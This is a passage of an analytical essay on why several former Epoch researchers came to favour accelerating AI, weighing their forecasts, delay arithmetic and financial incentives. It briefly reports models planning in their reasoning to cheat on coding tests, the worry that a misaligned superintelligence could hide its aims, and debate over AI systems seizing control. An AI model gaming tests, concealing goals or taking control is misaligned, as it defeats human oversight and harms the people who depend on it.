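When Mechanize launched, its founders still expected AGI much later than most people at the big labs did. Erdil told Patel that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu put it about five years earlier.

They reasoned partly from computing power. The compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Over that time, by Besiroglu's rough count, AI had gained one major ability for every three orders of magnitude: first complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning and coding. He thought perhaps three or four orders of magnitude remained before building data centres, power plants and chip factories would take a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would allow about one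 more major ability, but he named at least three that AI might need to do a remote worker's job: staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as people do.

They also thought that jobs are harder to automate than they look. Erdil said that booking flights takes up little of a travel agent's working day, so software that books flights does not replace the agent. He and Besiroglu drew on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for AI, and the reverse. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect movement and perception but hardly any time to perfect chess. Erdil told Barnett that chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing, counting gains from better software, to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. The gap between those players is wide because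 evolution never optimised people for chess. He expected machines to have more trouble with tasks that almost everyone does competently, such as handling objects or adapting a plan.

Many people who expect AGI soon also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Besiroglu doubted this because researchers need chips to run experiments. He pointed out that most important advances come from labs with a lot of computing power, and that several of those advances were ways to use chips more efficiently. Patel countered with an informal survey by Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third as much progress. If that is right, progress grows with roughly the cube root of compute, and a large number of AI systems doing research could achieve a lot on a fixed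 stock of chips. Erdil answered that each surveyed researcher benefits from experiments that others run, and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry loses most of its chips. Besiroglu admitted that the data were poor.

According to the notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), both men expected the economy to double every year or two once AI could do most work, so neither is a sceptic about AI in the usual sense.

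### Is a takeover unlikely?

These four base their case for acceleration on four main premises: AI is unlikely to take over or wipe people out, delay would barely reduce that risk, the benefits of AI would be enormous, and the people who count most are those alive now. Forecasters can study the benefits fairly directly, but they have much less evidence about the risk or how much delay would reduce it. Whether to put living people first is mostly a moral question.

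Barnett argues from how AI systems behave today. Models have become better at doing what users want and at following their safety guidelines, and Barnett sees no evidence that this behaviour is an act. When Erdil made a similar argument to Patel, Patel cited an OpenAI paper on models that openly planned, in their written reasoning, to cheat on coding problems. Erdil compared the models to pupils who find the answer key printed on the back of the test.

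The behaviour of a model weaker than its makers is only limited evidence of how a much stronger one would behave. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims and abilities. Barnett objects that such arguments rest on a bare logical possibility. His objection is fair, since no amount of good behaviour could answer them, but it does not show that such concealment is unlikely.

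Erdil also made an economic argument. He accepted that AI systems would eventually do most of the world's work and could probably seize control if they all agreed to. But he thought they would have little reason to, because they would already receive nearly all the income and would lose more than they gained by breaking the laws and habits that let everyone cooperate. He compared them to the United States, which could easily invade Guatemala but does not. Patel replied that the East India Company could have kept trading with India's rulers but conquered them instead. Mowshowitz asked on thezvi why AI systems that owned almost everything would not take the rest, and why they would keep paying for the public goods that keep humans alive.

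Besiroglu thought a bargain was more likely than a war, because groups with different values usually fight only when something else goes wrong, such as one side misjudging the other's strength. When Patel objected that humans might bargain away control of the future for small concessions, Besiroglu said a peaceful handover worried him much less. Erdil said he would be surprised if biological humans were still making all the important decisions in a million years, with or without AI.

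These replies suggest that Erdil and Besiroglu rate the danger as low partly because they do not count a peaceful loss of human control as a disaster. Someone who does could accept all their forecasts and still rate the danger much higher. Sevilla agrees with them about speed, but gradual disempowerment is one of his main fears.

### Would delay make AI safer?

Barnett argues that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed the next version. He thinks halting AI would mostly interrupt that process. Erdil made a related argument about research, telling Patel that someone trying to solve alignment in 2016 with that year's computers would have got nowhere, because the useful discoveries came from studying much larger models. If development stopped now, he expected researchers to be similarly stuck ten years later.

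This argument has considerable merit, since much safety research studies the behaviour of large models, which researchers could not do before those models existed. But it is a stronger case for continuing to build AI than for building it faster. A commenter called titotal raised this objection under Barnett's post, arguing that if society learns to handle a technology by living with it, a slower pace leaves more time to learn between versions. He asked Barnett how fast AI should go, and Barnett's replies there do not give a speed. The comparison with aeroplanes also assumes that people survive the early failures, which those who fear extinction doubt.

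Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general language models. Barnett rejected the idea because he expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He wrote that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks general agents are the most useful kind for the same reason that they worry people, so nobody can remove the danger and keep all the usefulness. This argument fits Mechanize's business well, but in making it Barnett also concedes that the most helpful products would be the most dangerous.

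### What a year of delay costs

The founders expect benefits well beyond medicine. Erdil told Patel that the gain in living standards would probably exceed all the gains since 1800. He expected wages to rise at first and eventually fall, but he thought people would by then own enough capital to live well. On thezvi, Mowshowitz doubted that people who had lost their economic power would keep their property for long. Still, the founders and Barnett put much of their case in terms of deaths, which are easier to count than living standards.

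About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 62 million die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent every one of those deaths, and count only people alive now. Delaying AI by a year then costs 62 million lives. It also saves lives on average if it makes extinction less likely, and the two balance when the cut in extinction risk is:

62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. On these assumptions, he is right in both cases. The one-year delay would save 820 million lives on average and lose 62 million, while the ten-year delay would save 82 million on average and lose about 620 million. A ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by about 7.6 points to be worthwhile.

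The founders' own figures are higher. Barnett wrote that nearly a billion people would die during a decade of delay, and Erdil told Patel that a year's delay might cause 100 million deaths, or perhaps 150 or 200 million. Annual deaths will rise as the world's population ages, but they will stay well below Erdil's figures for the next few years. A one-year delay has to cut extinction risk by 1.2 percentage points to break even if 100 million people die each year, and by 2.4 points if 200 million do. The larger figures make delay look harder to justify than it is, but they don't change whether it is justified in either of Barnett's examples.

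The assumption that AI would prevent every death matters more. If AI would prevent only half of them, the break-even point halves to 0.38 points. Barnett's second example depends heavily on this assumption. His ten-year delay saves 82 million lives on average, or 13% of the 620 million deaths expected during that time. If AI would eventually prevent less than about 13% of deaths, he should accept the delay.

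Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, doubted that the medical benefits would come quickly. Drug companies rarely lack ideas for new drugs, he wrote, and testing and approval take at least about seven years, so even AGI in 2030 would not much change the drugs people take until the early 2040s. He also complained that Barnett calls the distant harms of AI unpredictable while treating its benefits as certain. The second objection is stronger. A lag does little to reduce the harm of delaying AGI, because if cures arrive twelve years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year still delays the cures by a year. The expected harm is smaller if the cures might never come, or if medicine might have found them anyway.

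The break-even point also depends on how many years of life are at stake. If AI cures ageing, everyone who avoids death gains centuries. If it only treats some diseases of old age, a typical patient might gain ten years, whereas the average person alive today would lose about 40 years to extinction. In that case, if we count years of life instead of deaths, a one-year delay would break even by lowering extinction risk by about 0.19 percentage points, a quarter of the original figure.

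The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, built a fuller model of the same choice. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then gives people longer lives on average than never launching it, provided that:

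(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33% by the same comparison. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting either level of risk, because people can also wait.

When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research continues, the best choice depends on how dangerous AI is at the start and how quickly it gets safer. Launching at once is usually best if the starting risk is low, while a higher risk usually justifies waiting, though rarely for as long as ten years. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting gains little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait is enough. The best launch date moves later if people care less about the distant future than about the next few years, because they then give little weight to most of the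 extra centuries. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. The Mechanize founders also want speed, but they have not argued for a final pause.

Sevilla once said that he would not wait 100 years to cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because by then almost everyone he knows would be dead. He added that he did not think anyone really faced this choice. If only people alive now count, and a bad outcome means that everybody dies, he is clearly right. Cutting the risk by 14 points would save about 1.1 billion lives on average, but nearly all of the 8.2 billion people alive today would die during the wait. He also said that he would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.15%. Compared with cutting it to 1%, that would save only about 70 million more of the people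 alive today, far too few to change the answer. Either he was speaking loosely, or he gives future generations some weight.

### Whose lives count?

Everything so far leaves out people who have not been born. The break-even points for a one-year delay show that including them changes the result more than any plausible correction to the death rate.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify one year's delay |
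|---|---|
| AI prevents every death; only people alive now count | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths; only people alive now count | 0.38 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of all deaths; only people alive now count | 0.08 points |
| AI prevents every death; 8.2 billion future people count equally | 0.38 points |
| AI prevents every death; 10²³ future people count equally | about 0.00000000000006 points |

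The last row comes from an older essay by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that if humanity survives and settles other star systems, the future could contain more than 10²³ people, so even a tiny cut in extinction risk is worth more than saving everyone alive today. Barnett answers that the essay was about disasters that end intelligent life, such as an asteroid strike, whereas AI systems that killed humanity could build a civilisation of their own. He also doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years.

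Under Barnett's post, a commenter, Denkenberger, replied that a future run by AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one run by humans, and that with so many lives at stake even a slight difference would be enormous. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would probably just postpone the loss of human control, and only briefly by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also thought an eventual loss of control was likely, but said Barnett's argument required it to be certain. The arithmetic supports Denkenberger, because if humans had one chance in a billion of keeping control for good, the expected number of future lives would still be 10¹⁴, about 12,000 times the number of people alive today.

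Barnett can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting the calculation, and he does. He has called it a ghastly moral position to treat the living as a rounding error. Many people who have never thought about AI would agree with him, but this is a moral conviction that he could not have got from Epoch's research. Erdil put the point more carefully, telling Patel that how much to care about people not yet born is a separate question from how far anyone can affect their lives. Forecasting can help answer the second question. Besiroglu thought people today were in a worse position to improve the distant future than someone in the 1500s was to improve the present, because far more will change. Patel offered the campaign against slavery as an example of people deliberately improving the distant future, and Erdil replied that economic change would probably have ended slavery anyway.

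Haggstrom objects to leaving out future generations and is angry with Bostrom for first publishing a calculation that counts only existing people. Bostrom says he has left the rest for later work. Haggstrom also doubts that existing people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks most of them would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anybody builds superintelligence. Barnett worries about coercion by governments, and has compared one that blocks AI, and the cures it might bring, to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head.

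### Opposite timelines, similar choices

Beliefs about timing do not seem to have driven these people, since those who expected AGI soon and those who expected it late acted in similar ways. Aschenbrenner thought AGI plausible by 2027. Patel summarised his view as being that current models are already something like young AGIs, held back by removable limits such as too little time to think or no access to workplace software. Besiroglu answered that people could have said the same of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and that no amount of extra training on text would have turned it into a general intelligence. Their forecasts were more than ten years apart, though they were based on the same models. Aschenbrenner went on to start an investment fund and urge America to stay ahead, and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize.

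The founders of Mechanize also disagreed with each other about timing. Erdil expected rapid growth to start in about 35 years and Barnett in 10 to 15, yet within months they had founded the company together. Kokotajlo, who expected AGI sooner than either of them, co-wrote *AI 2027* and warns people about AGI.

Either timeline can support haste or caution, depending on a person's other beliefs. Someone who expects AGI soon may conclude that who builds it matters most. Someone who expects it late may see each new model as an ordinary product, with plenty of time to correct mistakes, and regard every year of waiting as a year of needless deaths. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts that takeover is more likely if AGI comes soon, and notes that a longer wait would give people more time to understand the problem. But it also predicts that authoritarian countries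 will control more of the future if AGI comes late, which some people would take as a reason to hurry.

Timing alone therefore explains little about who came to favour speed. The Mechanize founders and Sevilla do share a strong concern for people alive today, and they doubt that delay would help. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, has written about the danger as a serious problem and argues mainly from national rivalry.

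### How the forecasts have fared

Twenty months after the interview, it is too early to settle a forecast for the 2040s, but some of the reasoning behind it can be tested. Besiroglu thought AI still lacked several abilities, including staying on course over long tasks. In the interview, Patel asked the two men about a trend measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The length of the tasks that models could finish, measured by how long a person would need, was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about sevenfold since the interview, and by 2030 models could do work that takes a person a month or more.

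Erdil objected that METR's tasks were self-contained and easy to grade, while real work involves vague instructions and large bodies of existing code. A similar objection applies to the games-console test that Mechanize, the company he co-founded, released in May 2026, because the agent has a clear goal. Still, Erdil had said in April 2025 that agents could not even book a flight properly, and about a year later Mechanize was testing them on 24 hours of programming.

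Doing everything a remote worker does may take more than finishing long tasks. But if anything like METR's trend continues, 2040 looks much too late.

Besiroglu gave Patel examples of what would change his mind, including an AI that could finish a newly released video game it had never seen and annual revenue of around $500 billion for OpenAI, more than forty times what Erdil expected it to earn in 2025. He also said that if AGI did arrive by 2027, the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be "quite high", because AGI would have come without the huge growth in computing power that he thought it needed.

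The founders' own reasoning implies that AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. They were relaxed about takeover partly because they expected change to spread slowly through thousands of companies, and Erdil agreed that a sudden explosion inside one lab could give a single person's preferences far too much influence. Mowshowitz similarly wrote on thezvi that automating ordinary work now could be mostly beneficial if superintelligence is decades away, but that it leaves everyone less time to prepare if superintelligence is near.

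Shorter timelines do not seem to have slowed any of them down. Erdil had already brought his forecast forward by ten years when he co-founded Mechanize. Barnett published his defence of acceleration in January 2026 and was still arguing in March that general-purpose agents would do the most good. Besiroglu went to Google DeepMind in August. Their moral argument gives them no reason to stop as AGI gets closer, since a cure that arrives sooner reaches more of the people alive today. But in their argument about risk, they assumed a slow and widely shared transition. An early AGI would make that less likely, which gives them a reason to stop.

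## Did money and career prospects drive the change?

The founders of Mechanize had a reason to slow down if AGI was coming sooner than they had expected, but by April 2026 investors had just valued their company at half a billion dollars, which gave them a reason to continue. Critics who use the word "sellout", which Barnett rejects, claim that money explains the change in views. The sums are large enough for this to be plausible, but most of the money came after the researchers had formed their opinions, so it is hard to tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

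### What nonprofits and AI companies pay

Epoch AI's *Researcher, Consultations*, a job notice from about October 2025, listed a salary of around $100,000 a year. Its 2026 notice, *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, lists $115,000 to $185,000 for researchers and $168,000 to $300,000 for senior researchers. Mechanize was offering software engineers $500,000 within about six months of its launch, according to *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025). A later Mechanize advertisement, *Software Engineer*, listed a lower base salary of $350,000, plus equity and bonuses. The best performers could earn more in bonuses than in salary, for a total of over $700,000 a year excluding equity. Applicants needed to know Python but did not need AI experience.

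Some safety nonprofits pay far more than Epoch. METR offered $286,000 to $503,000 in its job posting *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs. But nonprofits have no shares to give their staff, and shares make up much of the pay at the labs. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by Fortune (2026). Some OpenAI researchers and engineers also received one-off bonuses of several million dollars, Calcalist reported.

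| Employer and job | Year | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, researcher (consultations) | 2025 | about $100,000 |
| Epoch, researcher | 2026 | $115,000–185,000 |
| Epoch, senior researcher | 2026 | $168,000–300,000 |
| METR, evaluation staff | 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| Mechanize, software engineer | 2025 | $500,000 |
| Mechanize, software engineer | 2026 | $350,000, plus bonuses and equity |
| OpenAI, average employee | 2025 | $1.5 million in stock, plus salary |

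When Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, its staff became richer still. Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At the offer price of $83, that was worth roughly:

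1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so the average is around $44 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar estimate of over $40 million. Early employees raise the average a great deal. Cameron cites an estimate that at most 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which leaves nearly half the staff below that.

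Nobody could have known these figures when Mechanize launched in April 2025, and none of the five acceleration advocates worked at Anthropic. But Mechanize's founders had spent years estimating how much AI might be worth, and Dyos reported that they publicly called their own potential market "absurdly large". Demand for their product, RL environments, was also growing quickly. By September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, according to a report in The Information that Barber and Denain cited in Epoch's newsletter.

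### What Mechanize and Aschenbrenner's fund came to be worth

Mechanize announced on 24 April 2026 that it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* says that valuation includes the new cash, so the new investors bought about 1.8% of the company. The founders, their staff and earlier backers held the rest, worth about $490 million on paper. However, the price a few investors pay for less than 2% of a company is a poor guide to what anyone would pay for all of it.

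In August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four people familiar with the talks. Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology, so Mechanize could still license it to others (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). Mechanize would also remain a separate company and keep ownership of its technology, according to ifeng. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google wanted help with coding, where many people thought its agents were worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

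Google had completed the deal by 12 September. More than ten Mechanize engineers had followed Besiroglu to Google DeepMind, according to Sina, which summarised a second Business Insider report. Most of them worked on mid-training, a stage between a model's first training on a huge body of text and its final tuning. Mechanize continued under a new chief executive. Sina wrote that the company had lost its founding team, but Besiroglu was the only founder it named.

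Google and Mechanize did not disclose the final price, and what each founder received is not public. Dividing $1.5 billion by 35 employees gives about $43 million each, close to the average at Anthropic. This is a poor guide to what each person received, because the $1.5 billion figure comes from talks that were still going on and shareholders would normally divide such a payment according to what they own.

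According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, Aschenbrenner's fund started with roughly $225 million from its backers, grew past $20 billion, and then lost about two-thirds of its value in July 2026 while reportedly running leverage of about four to one. The fund sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount to repay its lenders, but in November it still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch with borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

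### Selling out, self-persuasion and drift

Money and career prospects can affect people in at least three ways, and critics seldom say which they mean. A person might take a job for the money while still believing the work is harmful. Someone else might come to believe the work is good because they want it to be. Over several years, a third person might adopt the opinions of colleagues whose respect they want, without any particular job offer in mind.

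The evidence for each of these would look different. Someone who knowingly chose the money would hold private views that differ from their public ones. Motivated reasoning should move a person's views towards their financial interest once they have that interest or can see it coming. Drift should be gradual and should also affect people who never profit from their new views.

There is little evidence that any of the five knowingly put money ahead of their beliefs. None of them has said that money was the main reason, and nobody has produced a private message in which one of them admits thinking faster AI is a bad idea. The Decoder reported that Barnett defends Mechanize on ethical grounds, arguing that the gain from a richer society outweighs the harm from lost jobs. If he believes this, he was not acting against his conscience.

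Money could still help to explain why the founders started Mechanize. They could have kept arguing for faster AI at Epoch, as Sevilla does. A company that supplies the top labs gives its founders more influence over the pace of AI than a newsletter does, and it also gives them shares. Either a sincere wish for faster AI or a desire to get rich could have led them to start it, so the decision alone is weak evidence of which motive mattered more.

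### Experiments on self-serving judgement

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and a colleague, reports the best-known experiment on motivated reasoning in a dispute. The researchers gave pairs of participants the papers from a real lawsuit in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant in each pair acted for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Each privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and what they thought the judge had awarded, and received a small payment if that guess was accurate. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

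The experimenters varied when people learned which side they were on. When people knew before reading the case papers, the motorcyclist's side guessed that the judge had awarded about $18,600 more than the driver's side guessed, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When people found out only after reading the papers and writing down their guesses, the gap was about $6,900, which could be due to chance, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Both groups had the same evidence and the same reward for guessing correctly, so knowing their side early seems to have changed how people read the evidence.

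In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein described two attempts to correct the bias. Telling participants about it in advance did not shrink the gap, because they expected their opponents to be biased but made no allowance for bias in themselves. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

Professional training does not seem to remove the problem. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes a test in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though nobody paid them to say so.

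Practice in arguing both sides of a question may not protect forecasters from being swayed by their own interests. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied a similar case, international debating competitions where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters moved their factual beliefs towards whatever helped their assigned side, and became more confident that it was right. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing the opposing arguments, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times higher.

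The classic evidence for drift is older and doesn't involve money. In *Personality and Social Change* (1943), Theodore Newcomb studied the students of Bennington College, a small women's college in Vermont where most students came from conservative families but few teachers were conservative. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred Alf Landon, the Republican, compared with 15% of juniors and seniors. Newcomb also found that the most admired students tended to be less conservative.

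The bargaining experiments may apply to AI, because the evidence about AI risk is at least as ambiguous as the papers in a lawsuit, and people seem to judge most selfishly when evidence is ambiguous. The stakes are also millions of times larger than the few dollars at stake in an afternoon's bargaining. But the experimenters assigned sides at random, so they could conclude that the side caused the opinion. The founders of Mechanize picked their own side, possibly because of what they already thought. The experiments also measured group averages, and some participants in every group were probably unbiased. They show that a financial stake can bias an honest person's judgement, but not that it biased Barnett's or Besiroglu's.

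Even a small bias could change the view of someone who was close to undecided. Suppose a person thinks a one-year delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That is above the simplest break-even point of 0.76 points, so they should favour the delay. If self-interest lowers their estimate by a third, to 0.67 points, they should oppose it. They would still feel that their view followed from their estimate, and no outsider could detect a shift of a third of a point.

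### Analysts who later join the firms they judged

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied careers rather than short laboratory experiments. They identified analysts at credit rating agencies who left to work for companies they had been rating, and compared their ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but the researchers found no sign that they inflated their ratings of other companies.

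But the hope of a better job can also make people stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the commission had generally pursued their cases harder than colleagues who stayed, though the pattern was weaker in Washington. One explanation is that they were showing future employers how good they were.

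An AI forecaster resembles both groups in some ways. Labs have good reason to hire people who measure AI accurately, so the prospect of a job there could make a forecaster's measurements better. That prospect gives them much less reason to be careful about whether faster AI is desirable, because no employer can check their record on that question. On the other hand, a credit analyst who inflates a firm's rating helps that one firm, whereas a researcher who argues for faster AI helps the whole industry a little, and no particular lab owes them a job for it.

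### Which came first, the opinion or the stake?

Dates are easier to check than motives. If money changed someone's opinion, the change should normally come after they received the money, or at least after they had the prospect of it.

| Person | Early public argument for speed or against delay | Known financial stake | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Essays and posts, 2023–24 | Mechanize, April 2025 | Opinion first |
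| Erdil | Essay on automation, March 2025 | Mechanize, April 2025 | Too close to tell |
| Besiroglu | Mechanize launch, April 2025 | Mechanize, April 2025 | Same time |
| Sevilla | Posts on X, April 2025 | None known beyond his nonprofit job | No stake to compare |
| Aschenbrenner | *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Investment fund, June 2024 | Same time |

Of these researchers, Barnett most clearly held his views before he had a financial reason to. In September 2023 he published *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which argued that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended and do serious harm. In 2024 he wrote posts questioning the moral case for delay. Mechanize did not yet exist, and Epoch, where he worked, depended heavily on a funder that worried about AI. If his pay had any influence on what he wrote, it should have made him more cautious about criticizing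 a pause or delay.

It is harder to tell whether money influenced Erdil. In March 2025 he and Barnett published *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* in Epoch's newsletter. About four weeks later, Mechanize's announcement used much the same claim to explain why the company would be valuable. Companies take time to set up, so the founders may well have been planning theirs when the essay appeared. But Erdil had been forecasting a long wait for AGI since at least 2023, before the company existed, though his public enthusiasm for faster AI does not predate it.

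The test cannot be applied to Besiroglu without an earlier statement from him about how fast AI should be developed. Lin's recollections help his case a little because they go back several years, but they do not include him campaigning for faster AI.

Aschenbrenner launched his fund alongside the essay that made him famous, so the timing fits the suspicion that he wrote it to attract investors. But some of the essay's main ideas are older. In March 2023 he published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, which argued that AGI was a serious prospect and that far too few capable people were working on making it safe. He had also warned OpenAI about foreign spies before he launched the fund, so both his belief in AGI and his fear of foreign rivals seem to predate it. The fund may still have affected how he presented these views, or how much weight he gave to danger relative to American victory.

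Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch and says he turned down the major labs, is the best evidence against a purely financial explanation. A senior job at one would probably have paid several times his salary. Critics could answer that his position at Epoch has other rewards, such as influence and access to people at the labs, but he would have had those even if he had kept his opinion to himself.

The timing test can miss bias that begins before a job or investment is on offer. The credit analysts skewed their ratings before they changed jobs, and a researcher can likewise lean towards an industry that might hire or fund them one day. By 2024 anyone at Epoch could see that AI companies were growing rich and valued people who could build good evaluations. Someone who expected to want a job or an investment from the AI industry had a reason to avoid sounding hostile to it. This explanation is less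 likely for older opinions, and Barnett's 2023 essay is hard to explain by an opportunity that appeared in 2025, though dates alone can't rule out such a motive completely.

The test also doesn't show how money might affect people's views after they form them. Barnett published his fullest defence of acceleration in January 2026, when he was a co-founder of a company that would announce a $500 million valuation three months later. He already held that opinion, but by then changing it would have cost him a lot of money. The same was true of Erdil and Besiroglu. They had given Patel examples of evidence that would change their minds about timing, which was a good habit, since listing the weaknesses in one's own case is the remedy that worked in Babcock and her colleagues' research. It would have been even more useful to say what would persuade them that faster AI was a mistake, because their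 income depended much more on that question.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch had received money from OpenAI before Mechanize existed. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and extremely hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch did not say that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had passed 2%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

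The arrangement became controversial in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor using the name Meemi wrote on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Some might have declined to help a lab improve its models, and others had presumably assumed that a nonprofit's benchmark was independent of the companies whose models it tested. People also wondered whether OpenAI had seen the answers.

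Besiroglu replied for Epoch three months before he announced Mechanize. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that a lab was providing funding, and it had not named the lab. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

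Later that month Epoch published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. Epoch could then check whether a model did unusually well on problems whose answers OpenAI had seen. The set was a reasonable safeguard, but when the o3 result first appeared, outsiders had to trust a verbal promise.

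Epoch published a result unfavorable to OpenAI despite taking its money. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10%, far below the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. The difference did not prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version and had probably allowed it more computing power. Still, if Epoch had wanted above all to please its customer, it could have waited for a more flattering result.

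The episode is therefore better evidence of a failure to disclose than of a change in anyone's opinions. But by 2024 Epoch was producing graded tasks for a leading lab under contract, and one of the people accountable for the contract soon left to sell graded tasks full time. The timing test is less reassuring than it looks in Besiroglu's case, because he had a working relationship with a possible customer well before he had shares in a company.

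### Incentives to believe in the danger

People who warn about AI also have careers to protect. A safety researcher who decided that the risk was negligible would lose the main reason for their job, and a grantmaker who decided the same would have to explain years of spending. Safety organisations raise money by persuading donors that the problem is serious and that more staff would help solve it. The work can also pay very well, with salaries of up to $503,000 at METR. If Barnett's arguments deserve extra scrutiny because of Mechanize, arguments for delay from people who live on safety grants deserve some too.

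A technical safety researcher who stops worrying can often take a better-paid job at an AI company, so they have little financial reason to stay worried. The prospect of losing friends and the respect of colleagues may be a stronger deterrent. After seeing how Elmore and others treated Besiroglu, a researcher with doubts could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to express them. People who work on campaigns or policy have fewer well-paid alternatives at the labs, so they probably face more financial pressure to stay worried.

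Many safety researchers also stand to gain financially if AI succeeds. Those at Anthropic presumably hold shares in the company, as their colleagues do. Fore reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If some of that goes to AI safety, nonprofits in the field will be able to hire more people when Anthropic's share price rises. These nonprofits would then benefit from both public fear of AI and the rapid growth of a company that builds it, and it is hard to say which way that would bias them.

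Statements that go against a person's financial interest are better evidence of what they believe. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Barnett risked much less, but he also went against his immediate financial interest when he argued against a pause while working for a nonprofit that depended on donors worried about AI. Both men were probably sincere, though they disagree about almost every important question in this debate.

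## Did working close to fast-advancing AI draw them in?

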